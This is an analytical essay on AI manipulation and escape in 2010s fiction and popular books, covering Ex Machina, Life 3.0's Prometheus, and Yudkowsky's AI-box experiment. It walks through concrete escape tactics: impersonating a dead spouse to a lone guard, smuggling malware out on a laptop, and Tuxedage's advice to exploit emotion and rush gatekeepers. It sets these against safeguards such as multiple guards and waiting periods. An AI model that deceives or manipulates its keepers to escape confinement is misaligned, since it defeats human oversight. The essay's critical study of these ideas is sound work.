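# Manipulative AI in takeover stories of the 2010s, from Ex Machina to Life 3.0

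## Background: the works and what manipulation means

A takeover story is a film, novel or scenario in a popular book in which an artificial intelligence (AI), or a group of people using one, gains decisive power over others. In several such stories from the 2010s, the machine manipulates people instead of attacking them with robot armies. Two are by far the best known. In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), written and directed by Alex Garland, a confined robot called Ava wins over the programmer who has come to evaluate her. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opens his mostly nonfiction book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omegas, a secret team inside a technology company, who use an AI named Prometheus to build a media empire and steer world politics. Prometheus is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

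### The works

Stories about manipulative machines are much older than the 2010s. In Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor gives a robot the face of Maria, a woman the city's workers trust, and the robot goads them into a riot. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute, restricted by law and by its owners, assembles a crew of damaged people to free it and talks to them while posing as people they know. The 2010s added a cluster of such stories within a few years, along with popular nonfiction arguing that something similar could really happen.

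| Date | Work | Form and premise | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | *Avogadro Corp* | Self-published novel by William Hertling; an email tool built to make messages persuasive begins writing its own | First of four novels |
| 2011–2016 | *Person of Interest* | CBS television series; two rival surveillance AIs work through human agents | 103 episodes |
| 2013 | *Her* | Film by Spike Jonze; a lonely man falls in love with his operating system (nobody takes over anything) | Academy Award for Best Original Screenplay |
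| October 2013 | *Our Final Invention* | Nonfiction by James Barrat on the dangers of advanced AI | Second edition in 2023 |
| April 2014 | *Transcendence* | Film; a dying scientist's uploaded mind gathers power with his wife's help | About $103 million in cinemas |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Nonfiction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom | *New York Times* bestseller |
| December 2014 | *Ex Machina* | Film; a robot, her maker and her evaluator in an isolated house | About $38 million in cinemas |
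| 2016–2022 | *Westworld* | HBO television series; a theme-park android pressures two technicians into upgrading her | Four seasons |
| August 2017 | *Life 3.0* | Nonfiction with a fictional prelude | Two weeks on the main US nonfiction list |

*Ex Machina* cost about $15 million to make and took in $38 million, which was a success for a small film but not blockbuster earnings. At ten dollars a ticket, that is just under four million admissions, not counting home viewing.

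It is harder to estimate how many people read *Life 3.0*. The New York Times (2017), in its *Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers*, ranked the book eleventh on 17 September and fifteenth a week later. Those are the only two weeks in the chart history on The Bestseller Observatory's *LIFE 3.0* page. Penguin, the British publisher, advertises the book on its *Life 3.0* page as an international bestseller and one of Barack Obama's favourite books of 2018. People could also read the opening story without the book, because Nautilus published an excerpt as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The economist Robin Hanson, in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, counted 19 pages of fiction at the front of the book, so even readers who gave up early will have met the Omegas.

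A university press published *Superintelligence*, and academics took it up. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures*. When *Life 3.0* came out, the science journalist Dan Falk wrote in Undark that readers who had worked through Bostrom's book would find some of Tegmark's material familiar (*In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*).

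### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Suppose a prisoner wants a guard to unlock a cell. There are several ways to go about it.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communication, honest or not. A prisoner who shows a guard a genuine release order is persuading honestly. Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, as when the prisoner forges the order. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgement or feelings instead of giving good reasons. For example, the prisoner might learn that the guard has lost a son and talk about sons every night until the guard can't bear to keep the door shut, though everything the prisoner says might be true. Coercion is getting one's way by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative, as when the prisoner threatens to have friends burn down the guard's house unless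 the guard opens the door.

Persuasion is the broadest of these terms, because a persuader can deceive or manipulate. Philosophers therefore usually contrast manipulation with *rational* persuasion, which means persuading by offering reasons.

They have agreed on little beyond that. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and says that no one has a broad theory of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts attempted definitions into three rough families. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, often because the person doesn't notice it. That fits subliminal advertising (if it worked as people imagine), but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, whose aim is obvious. The second treats manipulation as trickery. Its standard case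 is Iago, who feeds Othello false beliefs and groundless suspicions, but it also leaves out nagging. The third treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion, which includes nagging and guilt trips but leaves out Iago.

In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined two of these, arguing that a manipulator either deceives someone or plays on a supposed weakness. The definition given above is close to the second half of this. It treats deception as a common tool of manipulation rather than the same thing, because each can occur without the other. More patients agree to an operation when a surgeon says that 90 per cent survive it than when a surgeon says that 10 per cent die. Both statements are true and mean the same thing, and philosophers still disagree about whether deliberately choosing the first is manipulation.

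The surgeon's case is relevant to these stories. A robot that feigns love is deceiving, and few viewers would dispute that. It is much harder to classify a television channel that broadcasts only true stories but selects them to move voters in one direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can manipulate others even with purely factual information, by choosing which facts to present.

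Philosophers writing on free will also use "manipulation" for the wholesale reprogramming of a mind by brainwashing or brain surgery. The humans in *Ex Machina* and *Life 3.0* instead face charm, flattery and well-chosen information. Everyone has met these before, which is much of why the plots seem realistic.

### Power without hands

Any story about a scheming computer needs a way for software to act in the physical world. Software can't carry a key, hold office or own a house, and no court will enforce a contract it has signed, so it must work through machines it controls or people who act for it.

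A writer whose AI takes power through machines has to supply the machines and explain how the AI got control of them, while one whose AI works through people needs only a conversation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, describes manipulation as getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do, and hence as a form of power. It is close to the only form of power available at the start to a character with no body and no rights.

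Manipulation is also convenient for storytellers in other ways. Conversation is cheap to film, and Garland kept the budget of *Ex Machina* as low as he could so that he would have full creative freedom and no obligation to include conventional action scenes. A victim who opens the door himself is also more interesting to watch than one who gets shot. Audiences already understand loneliness and vanity, whereas a plot about molecular engineering has to be explained to them.

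The drawback of this convenience is that the writer controls both sides of the conversation. A knowledgeable viewer can ask how a character broke into a computer system, but when a character persuades someone, the script simply has the other person give in. The plot relies on the assumption that a real person in the same position would have given in too.

Nonfiction of the decade treated the idea more carefully. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) lists six skills that would help an AI gain power: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom calls each skill a "superpower" if the AI is good enough at it. He includes psychological modelling, rhetoric and persuasion under social manipulation, without separating the honest kinds from the dishonest. An AI with this skill could recruit human supporters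 and persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action. If its makers had "boxed" it, cutting it off from the outside world except through a narrow, watched channel, it could also persuade its gatekeepers, the people able to release it, to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had been acting out that last situation with volunteers since 2002, in a role-play called the AI-box experiment. Bostrom also imagines human collaborators serving as the AI's "legs and hands", and suggests that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough to get it through the secret phase of a takeover.

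According to Bostrom, an AI that is good at improving itself can build whatever skills it lacks, including empathy and political sense. He thinks the objection that computers are bad with people comes from picturing AI as an exaggerated human nerd, though he grants that a young system might fit that picture. In Tegmark's story, Prometheus likewise starts out far behind humans in social skills but very good at programming AI systems, and it develops its other skills later.

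Bostrom defines each superpower on his list by success at the task, so an AI with the social manipulation superpower could, more or less by definition, talk its way past its guards. The definition is not evidence that any machine could have such a skill, or that people can be swayed easily enough for it to exist. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom means abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. Superhuman persuasion in the ordinary sense is a much lower standard, met by changing minds clearly better than the best human persuaders could with the same access and time.

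The guide also includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse, since the elephant has a much bigger brain but does not control the mouse's life.

Some of what Bostrom describes needs no superhuman talent. In one scenario, which he borrows from Yudkowsky, an AI designs a molecular machine, orders the parts by email, and needs somebody to mix the contents of a few vials. It can pay that person, blackmail them or fool them with a cover story. Bostrom points out that people find gullible internet users and talk them into following simple instructions every day. Payment is an ordinary bargain and blackmail is coercion, so only the cover story, which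 is plain deception, has much to do with manipulation. Bostrom also mentions a takeover through hijacked politics and biased information, roughly the route *Life 3.0* would take three years later. He thinks it could work but might be needlessly slow, since it has to move at the speed of human minds. That slowness helps a novelist, because readers can follow what is going on.

### Why a machine would want to get out

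Fiction tends to give its machines a human motive for escape, as when Ava says she would like to see the outside world. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on such a motive. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals unaltered, thinking better, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Confinement hinders all of these, because people can switch off a boxed AI, rewrite it or refuse it more computers. Any of these would make the AI less likely to achieve its final goal, whether that is curing cancer or winning at chess.

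Tegmark illustrates the argument, which he credits to Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, with a story. A disease has killed everyone over five except you. Kindergartners have locked you in a cell and given you the job of helping humanity flourish. They are afraid you will get out, so they veto anything that looks risky. You can't show them how to plant food, because that would mean leaving the cell. You could write instructions, but first you would have to teach them to read. They won't bring you power tools, because they don't understand them well enough to be sure you couldn't use them to escape. Tegmark bets that you would try to break out *because* you share the children's goal and their meddling is slowing it down. He argues that Prometheus would see the Omegas the same way.

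Tegmark thinks an AI would not be loyal to the people who gave it its goal, and he compares this to birth control. Evolution gave humans a desire for sex because sex spreads genes. People who fully understand this still want sex and use contraception. They are loyal to the goal they have and feel no duty to evolution for giving it to them.

The example is persuasive partly because of the assumptions Tegmark builds into it. The gap in ability is as wide as that between an adult and a five-year-old, which Davis disputes. Prometheus has orders to reach its goal as fast as possible, so any delay counts as a failure. The goal also doesn't include the children's consent. If you were allowed to do only what the children agreed to, the case for breaking out would be weaker, though you would have a strong reason to influence what they agreed to. Bostrom himself cautions that the thesis can be used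 to predict that an agent will pursue these intermediate aims, but not how.

Tegmark offers three ways the adult in the cell might escape. The adult could break out by force, especially if five-year-olds built the prison. The adult could ask for a fishing rod, supposedly to teach the children to fish, and use it to hook the keys from a sleeping guard. Or the adult could sweet-talk a guard by arguing that the escape would be better for everyone. The fishing rod request is deception, but the sweet-talk in this case could be honest persuasion, since the argument may well be correct. Tegmark thinks it highly likely that Prometheus would escape from the Omegas, because even he and his readers can spot several glaring holes in their security.

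## Can a confined AI talk its way out?

The simplest plan for a dangerous AI is to confine it and communicate with it through a limited channel. In 2002 Yudkowsky argued against this plan in a short dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping the AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to the original programmers, until they feel sure it is safe. The other replies that a mind far above the human level would convince them to let it out. The first speaker can't imagine any words that would do this, and points out that a gatekeeper can always say no. The second answers that the AI would make the gatekeeper *want* to say yes, and offers to run an experiment.

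The argument has four premises:

1. Whether the AI gets out depends on a choice by a human gatekeeper.
2. The AI can talk to that gatekeeper.
3. There is something it could say, over however many conversations, that would change the gatekeeper's choice.
4. A superintelligent AI would find it and say it.

The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who expects the AI to stay confined has to reject at least one. The defender in the dialogue denies that any words could get the AI released, because none come to mind. That is a poor reason, since most victims of con artists couldn't have said beforehand which story would fool them.

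The plan for confining an AI can also help it get out. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky described his opponents as people who would build an AI and keep it confined until it convinced them that it was "Friendly", his word for an AI that is safe and well disposed towards people. Anyone with that policy has already agreed to release the AI if it says the right things, and can only hope that an unsafe AI couldn't sound just as convincing.

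Even if the right words would persuade a guard to release the AI, it might not find them in only a few tries. It would need to know a good deal about that particular guard, and it couldn't practise on the real person, because a clumsy attempt might end the conversations for good. How much it can learn about the guard and how many attempts it gets may matter as much as how clever it is.

### The AI-box experiment

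In Yudkowsky's role-play, one person plays an AI and another plays its gatekeeper, and they talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can resolve as firmly and as far in advance as they like not to release the AI. If the gatekeeper hasn't released it by the end of the two hours, the person playing the AI pays a small sum.

The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set after the second game, and says he had voluntarily kept to the AI player's half of it in both. Under these rules, the AI player can lie, flatter and frighten, but can't offer anything in the real world, such as $100 after the game, or threaten a visit from hired thugs. The gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. Tricking them into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept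 a blueprint or an internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

Gatekeepers have to keep talking, but they don't have to be reasonable. They can refuse without giving a reason or drop out of character. However, they can't insist on evidence that the AI player has no way to produce. If a gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player says "here it is" and both of them treat the cure as real. If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player says a week has passed. Gatekeepers must also decide alone, without consulting friends during the game or requiring the AI to persuade a committee.

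In March 2002 Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper with $10 at stake, and in July David McFadzean did so with $20. Both let Yudkowsky out. Other people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them too. They seemed more curious than convinced that they could resist, but the money tempted him, and he played three more games after checking that his opponents could afford to lose. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, saying that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

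The early wins were still being reported in 2025, when The Spectator wrote that at least two of the gatekeepers had chosen to open the box, although the "AI" had nothing of value to offer them. Yudkowsky is more modest on his own page, where he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide, based on their philosophy of science, whether that is better than no evidence.

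Nobody outside the games can tell how he won, because he and his opponents have never published what they wrote. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that he didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that they wouldn't have fallen for it. He also said, presumably as a joke, "I don't want anyone else to know the human root password". (A root password gives complete control of a computer.)

His first explanation has some merit, since an argument fitted to one person may well look feeble to another. But secrecy also means that outsiders can't tell whether a real AI could have used the same argument. The rules stop the AI player from bringing up real-world considerations, but the gatekeeper may still have them in mind. A gatekeeper who already worries about AI might feel that giving in would make a useful point, or just a better story than refusing for two hours.

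Without transcripts, everyone has to rely on memories, which change. According to the 2002 page, the AI player pays, and only if he stays in the box. But in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (his 2025 book with Nate Soares), Yudkowsky recalls staking nothing against the gatekeeper's $20 and says the gatekeeper paid.

Some people have doubted that the games took place at all, including one scientist in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread begun by Byzantine Laser on the forum of a science-fiction role-playing game. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written with Bostrom on confining an AI and posts on the forum as Arenamontanus, replied that he knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere. He still thought somebody should run the experiment properly, without the secrecy, and publish it so that academics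 could cite it as more than an anecdote.

### What the games are evidence of

If the wins were genuine, they are a fair reply to the belief Yudkowsky was trying to refute, that nothing even a superhuman AI could say would move a person who had made up their mind. If a human can persuade such a person in an evening of typing, with nothing real to offer, a superintelligence presumably could too. But the wins don't show how often such persuasion would work. At the start, Yudkowsky played only against people who wanted to use a box and who told him they couldn't imagine losing, so we don't know how he would have done against other opponents, such as a bored prison officer.

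A real AI might not find it easier to talk its way out than Eliezer Yudkowsky did when he played the AI in his AI-box experiments. It would be cleverer, and it would have more than two hours and real rewards to offer. But in the game, a cancer cure works because the AI player says it does, while a real AI would have to come up with one. The game's gatekeeper also has less reason to refuse, since giving in means forgoing $10 rather than possibly ending the world.

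The two defeats suggest that this matters. Once the gatekeepers had thousands of dollars of their own to lose, two out of three held out, and the one who gave in later said he had meant from the start to be indifferent to the money. Five games are too few to prove anything. But if the risk of losing a few thousand dollars can make a gatekeeper harder to persuade, the risk to humanity might too, though an AI that really could cure cancer would also have more to offer.

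Other people took up the game. The AI Alignment Forum's list of known experiments includes 26 run by Justin Corwin, and in 2024 *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* described another game in which the Gatekeeper let the AI out. These players, too, have mostly kept their logs private.

The most informative account is *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), by a pseudonymous player, Tuxedage. Tuxedage thought the original rules were too lenient on gatekeepers, who could type "k" after every message or check Facebook while the AI pleaded. Tuxedage's rules banned both. One of the two wins in the title was as the gatekeeper. The other was as the AI, against SoundLogic, who had agreed to play partly out of curiosity about what argument could persuade a gatekeeper to release the AI.

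Tuxedage has since advised people playing the AI to write a script in advance, look for what moves the particular gatekeeper, rely on emotion and keep up the pace so that the gatekeeper has no time to think. The persuasion seems to have worked on SoundLogic only for a while. When readers asked about the decision to release the AI, SoundLogic was unsure at first. After "a fair bit of thought", SoundLogic no longer endorsed the decision and suggested that Tuxedage had induced something like a phase of wanting to let the AI out.

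Someone who gives way under emotional pressure and disowns the choice after thinking it over was probably manipulated, although people do sometimes regret decisions they made for good reasons. The regret also suggests a simple defence, because a compulsory week's wait might have prevented that release. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a post by a player who lost as the AI, made much the same point, saying that if a real AI presented a plausible case, they would sleep on it and then ask some other smart people. The game's rules don't allow players to consult others, and a night's sleep in the game is only a line of text.

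Despite the advice, Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default and called the exceptions a statistical anomaly. Two more games followed to test whether the victory over SoundLogic had been skill or luck. Tuxedage reported in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that the gatekeeper won both.

### The Busy Child and the mice

Popular books carried the idea to readers who had never heard of the role-play. Barrat begins *Our Final Invention* with a chapter about an AI called the Busy Child, whose makers disconnect it from the internet just as it begins to improve itself. Two days later it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. Barrat asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice you can talk to. You might offer them money, much longer lives, or a recipe for a superb cheese torte and a machine to make it out of landfill. A smarter move would be to warn them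 that the cats are no doubt building their own AI, and promise to protect them from it.

Barrat's AI gets its practice by making copies of itself. The copies play out hundreds of rounds of the escape, drawing on the long human history of tricking people. They consider extreme friendliness, extreme threats, and playing dead in the hope that someone will plug the machine into a laptop to see what is wrong with it. But the copies are of the AI, not of the guard, so rehearsal helps only if the AI already has an accurate picture of the person it means to persuade, and the chapter doesn't explain where it would get one.

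Barrat uses chess to show how the contest between an AI and its guard would go. Two grandmasters who faced IBM's Deep Blue computer said it was like a wall coming at them. But chess is a poor comparison, because a guard who is losing an argument can still leave the box shut, while a losing chess player can't refuse to be in checkmate.

The cats are the best part of the chapter, and the argument about them doesn't depend on eloquence. A government that fears a rival's AI has a real reason to connect its own, and might do so without being tricked. Barrat also sees that the guards can't know whether the AI is telling the truth, which weakens all these offers. A sensible guard would discount the promises of the torte and immortality.

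### Steve and the laptop

Later in the chapter of *Life 3.0* that contains the kindergartners' prison, Tegmark tells the escape as a story about one guard, under the heading "Sweet-Talking One's Way Out". The Omegas keep Prometheus in a building that blocks all wireless signals. They talk to it through a terminal, under a strict rule against telling it anything about themselves or their workplace. But Prometheus has a copy of much of the world's data, and it has recorded the timing of every key they have pressed, so it can tell the operators apart by how they type. It infers that the junior people get the night shifts, matches odd spelling and grammar against writing samples from the internet, and works out which of them is Steve, whose wife recently died in a traffic accident.

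One night Steve is doing routine work at the terminal when his wife appears on the screen and asks if it is him. She says that Prometheus has brought her back. She can't see him because the camera is off, so she asks him to type "yes". He knows the rule, but Prometheus has never asked for anything improper before, and the Omegas' paranoia has begun to wear off. She keeps begging and gives him no time to think, as Tuxedage advises, and he types it.

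Then she asks him to turn on the camera. He knows this is a worse breach than the last one. She tells him she is terrified that his colleagues will find out about her and delete her, and that she longs to see him one more time. It seems harmless enough, and he turns the camera on. She cries with joy, says he looks tired but as handsome as ever, and is touched to see him in the shirt she gave him for his birthday.

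Prometheus has assembled the simulation of Steve's wife from YouTube videos, Facebook posts, and the books and short stories she wrote. She was a budding author, and the amount of material about her is one reason Prometheus chose Steve. It knows about the shirt because a friend tagged him in a party photo. It knows very little about the rest of the marriage, so the simulated wife keeps his attention elsewhere. She asks how he has been coping and tells him how much his speech at her memorial service, which a friend put online, moved her. Now that the camera is on, Prometheus can also see which of her mannerisms he recognises and adjust the others. She attributes whatever she doesn't know to lost memories that he can help her recover. Steve goes home in the small hours convinced that this is his wife and that she needs his help, much as she might after a stroke.

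They have agreed to tell nobody, because nobody else would understand. The following night, at her request, he brings in her old laptop and connects it to the terminal. It holds her diaries, emails and photographs from high school onwards, and he has been unable to open it since she died. He sees little risk, since the laptop has no internet connection. She works out the password within a minute and tells him with a smile that it was "steve4ever". They spend a happy evening talking about old times, and she is careful to hide that she now remembers far more of them than he does.

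She leaves a video on the laptop for him to watch at home. To be safe, he switches off his wireless network before he plays it. She appears in her wedding dress and tells him that Prometheus could do much more for the Omegas if they let it, including giving her a living body. Before the video ends, software that Prometheus has hidden on the laptop gets out through a neighbour's network, and Prometheus is free.

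Steve never decides to release Prometheus. He decides to type one word, turn on a camera, keep a secret and bring in a laptop, and each step looks small once he has taken the one before. None of it would have counted as a win in Yudkowsky's game, which excludes this sort of trick. (He did suggest a version in which the AI could win with a Trojan horse, but said he had no time to run it.)

Persuasion also accounts for only part of the escape. It gets Steve to bring the laptop into the building and take it home again. The rest depends on the laptop having had no security updates since its owner died, and on a second flaw in the computer that controls the terminal. With secure software, Prometheus would have stayed confined even if Steve had broken every one of those rules.

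This makes the story more believable than the role-play in one respect. Prometheus only has to get a grieving man to bend some rules that no longer seem urgent, rather than argue a determined person out of a firm resolution. It deceives him by posing as his dead wife, and it manipulates him, having picked him because he was bereaved. But Tegmark also makes the escape easier for Prometheus: Steve's wife left an unusual amount of writing behind, a friend filmed the memorial speech, the terminal has a camera, and nobody else is in the room or looks in Steve's bag.

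### Why prisoners stay in prison

Prisoners want to leave and have years to persuade their guards, yet very few talk their way out. Sandberg raised this point, which he had heard from a colleague, in the Byzantine Laser thread. He thought the reason was that a prisoner faces a system rather than an individual. The system can punish disloyal guards, check their decisions and enforce the rules, so humans who are weak individually are stronger together.

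Byzantine Laser added that a prisoner who wins over the guard on the cell block still has to get past the guard at the front door, who has no particular wish to help. The cell-block guard knows this and so is less likely to try to free the prisoner. An AI's keepers could copy this arrangement by giving control of its outside connections to people who never talk to it. Another user pointed out that psychologists regularly talk to prisoners without having the keys to their cells. Sandberg suggested sending the AI's answers to someone other than whoever asked the questions.

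Some invented numbers show how much this could help. If an AI has a one in ten chance each night of persuading a single guard to release it, it will almost certainly be out within two months. If it needs the consent of three such guards, who decide independently, its chance falls to one in a thousand per night. Over a year that still comes to about 31 per cent, which illustrates Barrat's remark that the humans "have to lose just once". An organisation could push the figure much lower by also replacing any guard who began to waver and making everyone wait a week before acting.

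This calculation assumes that the guards decide independently. If one persuaded guard can persuade the others, three guards may be little better than one, because the AI can start with the weakest. Yudkowsky's results don't settle this, because he gave the gatekeeper sole power over the decision. He listed some variants with committees, including one in which the AI could talk secretly to each member and the members could lie to one another about what it had told them, but he left them for others to try. In the same 2002 mailing-list discussion, Sandberg replied with a proposal to put a committee and an audience in a room with the AI on a computer link. He considered trying it on his gaming group but worried that they would be too easy to persuade, as they had just accepted an offer from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

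Tegmark accepts much of the objection that institutional safeguards could prevent such an escape. More careful Omegas, he says, might have always required at least two people at the terminal and recorded everything. They could also have permanently disabled sound and video, leaving typing as the only way to communicate. Any one of these precautions would have made it much harder for Prometheus to manipulate Steve. But Tegmark thinks a basic instability would remain, because Prometheus had superhuman powers of persuasion and could offer people so much of what they craved that "even group defection could be possible".

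This reply mostly assumes superhuman persuasion and does little to argue for it. It needs to show that an AI could win over several watchful people who know what it is trying to do. Tegmark thinks Prometheus could because it has superhuman powers of persuasion, but it has them because he wrote the story that way, years before researchers began to measure how well AI systems persuade. The case of Steve doesn't support the reply much either. The manipulation works on him because he is alone. His simulated wife's first concern is that his colleagues shouldn't find out, and a colleague on the same shift would have had no reason to want her back.

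The point about what people crave is better, because it doesn't depend on eloquence. Unlike most prisoners, an AI that really could cure diseases would have something to offer every member of a committee, and they might vote to accept after a calm discussion. That would be a bargain, but they couldn't make the AI keep its side.

Prisons do release people who make a good case to a parole board. Another user in the thread cited parole boards as a reason to doubt that humans can judge when an AI is safe to let out, though he admitted that his impression of them came from the media. The comparison is apt, because keepers who plan to release an AI once it has satisfied them are acting as a parole board. The prison example is strongest against the gatekeeper argument when the prisoners are serving life without parole.

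### A box that has to be useful

It is easy to confine an AI forever if, as one forum user said, you store it on a hard drive and never run it. But people build such a machine because they want something from it. In a 2000 mailing list post, *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, a contributor named Dan remarked that an AI with no means of communicating is just a "giant space heater", and that its owners might as well switch it off. Dan also found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI permanently locked up while it begged for a little access, perhaps only a web browser with someone watching. The AI would then be appealing to the public instead of its guards, and an institution that answers to voters might be easier to sway than a guard who answers to a supervisor.

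Yudkowsky and Soares now emphasize the AI's usefulness more than the weakness of gatekeepers. In their online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they imagine an AI that can talk to only one person, Alice. To get miraculous new technology out of it, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. The AI then has arms and legs, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice'". They complain that people mistake this for the claim that a clever AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They believe that claim too, but Alice can do harm without changing her mind about anything, while following her instructions to the letter.

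This argument is stronger than the original because it works even if nobody can ever talk a guard into opening the box. Sandberg had made a similar point on the forum, noting that "freeing" an AI might mean running a certain program or taking some innocent-looking advice. Tegmark, too, gives Prometheus a second way out through a film viewer named Fred, who believes he is solving a puzzle for prize money. The argument does require an AI that can hide a harmful purpose inside work that experts have examined. This kind of deception is a different skill from charming a lonely man at a terminal. Keepers could limit the danger by asking only for things they know how to check, but they would get less from the machine.

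All of this assumes that somebody is keeping the AI confined. Yudkowsky and Soares call the idea that AI companies might do so "rather quaint". Companies train their models on computers connected to the internet, let them run code, and give them access to people's email and calendars, because these abilities make a product earn more money. In the stories, a single person such as Steve, or Caleb in *Ex Machina*, stands between the AI and the world, whereas the companies opened the connection themselves without an AI having to ask.

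## Ex Machina: winning over the evaluator

When Caleb Smith first meets Ava, he has no power to release her. He is a 26-year-old programmer at Blue Book, the world's most popular search engine, and he thinks he has won a staff lottery for a week with its founder, Nathan Bateman. Nathan lives in the mountains with a silent housemaid named Kyoko. He built Ava, a robot with a young woman's face and visible machinery in her body, and keeps her behind glass. Caleb's job is to evaluate her, while Nathan has the keycard that opens the doors. Prisons also separate the job of evaluating inmates from control of the doors, but in Nathan's house that separation lasts less than a week.

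Nathan calls the evaluation a Turing test. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses with a machine and a person without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. When Caleb points out that Ava isn't hidden, Nathan replies that she would easily pass if Caleb heard only her voice, and that the real test is to show him she is a robot and see whether he still feels she is conscious. Garland said in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that he wrote a speech of this kind after someone who checked the script told him that a Turing test needs blind controls.

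### Six conversations

Garland divides the story into seven numbered sessions, and the last comes after Ava has left her room. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *Ex Machina (2014)*, the first session is mostly small talk. Ava says she has never met anyone except Nathan, and asks whether Caleb will come back tomorrow. That night the power fails and every door in the house locks.

In the second session Ava asks Caleb to be her friend, then complains that he learns about her while she learns nothing about him. Within a few minutes he has told her that he is single, has a small apartment on Long Island and has no brothers or sisters, and that his parents died in a car crash when he was 15. He was in the back seat, and he took up coding during nearly a year in hospital. She asks whether Nathan is a good friend, and Caleb has to admit that they have only just met. Then the power fails again,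 which shuts off the cameras. Ava tells him that Nathan isn't his friend and that he shouldn't trust anything Nathan says. When the power returns, she is talking innocently about books they might discuss. At dinner Nathan asks what she said during the cut, and Caleb claims she said nothing, so after two days he and Ava are keeping a secret from his employer.

In the third session, Ava tells Caleb she has never been outside and would like to stand at a busy traffic intersection and watch people. She suggests they go together, and he calls it a date. She puts on clothes to show him what she would wear, and asks if he is attracted to her. She thinks he is, because she can read his micro-expressions, which are tiny involuntary facial movements. She says that at night she wonders whether he is watching her on the cameras, and that she hopes he is.

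In the fourth session Caleb tells Ava he is there to find out whether she is conscious or only simulating consciousness. She says this makes her sad. During the next power cut he suggests that Nathan might be staging the blackouts to see how the two of them behave when they think they are alone. Ava answers that she causes them herself by reversing the current through the plates that charge her batteries. Caleb now has a second secret to keep, and this one could get Ava into serious trouble.

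In the fifth session, Ava tests Caleb. She warns him that she will know if he lies, and catches him lying about his favourite colour and his earliest memory. Then she asks if he is a good person, and he says he thinks so. Next she asks what will happen to her if she fails his test, and whether anybody can switch *him* off. The order is clever, because Caleb has to think about letting her die just after claiming to be good to someone who can tell when he lies. When the power goes, she says she wants to be with him and asks if he wants to be with her.

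Ava asks about being switched off, and Caleb gets the answer from Nathan, who tells him over drinks that she is one version in a series. For the next model, Nathan will extract her mind, add new routines and partly format it, which will destroy her memories. Caleb keeps refilling Nathan's glass until he passes out, then takes his keycard and finds recordings of earlier robots, including one who asks over and over why Nathan won't let her out. Kyoko peels back some of her skin to show Caleb that she is a robot too. By then he is so shaken that he cuts open his arm to check that he isn't one.

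At the sixth session, Caleb tells Ava that Nathan is going to reprogram her, and says this is the same as killing her. She says he has to help her. He tells her that he will get Nathan drunk again that evening, take his card and reprogram the doors, and that she will cut the power at ten o'clock.

Caleb had already used the stolen card the day before to change the lockdown procedure so that a power cut would open the doors instead of sealing them, because he suspected that Nathan was listening during the blackouts. Ava therefore first asks Caleb for help the day after he has done the one thing she needs. She never makes the request central to the AI-box experiment, to be let out, but gets Caleb to want to rescue her and work out how to do it himself.

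### After the doors open

Nathan has been listening through a battery-powered camera he planted in Ava's room. On the last evening he refuses to drink, plays Caleb the recording and explains the experiment. He is still telling Caleb what a success it was when the clock reaches ten and the power fails.

The rest of the escape has little to do with persuading Caleb. Nathan knocks him unconscious and goes to stop Ava. She attacks Nathan, but he overpowers her and breaks off her left forearm. Kyoko then stabs him in the back. Nathan disables Kyoko with a blow to the face, and Ava pulls out the knife and kills him with it. Without Kyoko and the knife, Nathan would probably have returned Ava to her room within minutes, despite Caleb's changes to the door settings.

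Ava had met Kyoko only moments earlier. They seem to speak, but Garland doesn't let the audience hear what they say. If Ava recruited her, it is the quickest persuasion in the film, though Kyoko needed little persuading. Nathan had used her as a servant and for sex, and had told his guest in front of her that she couldn't understand English.

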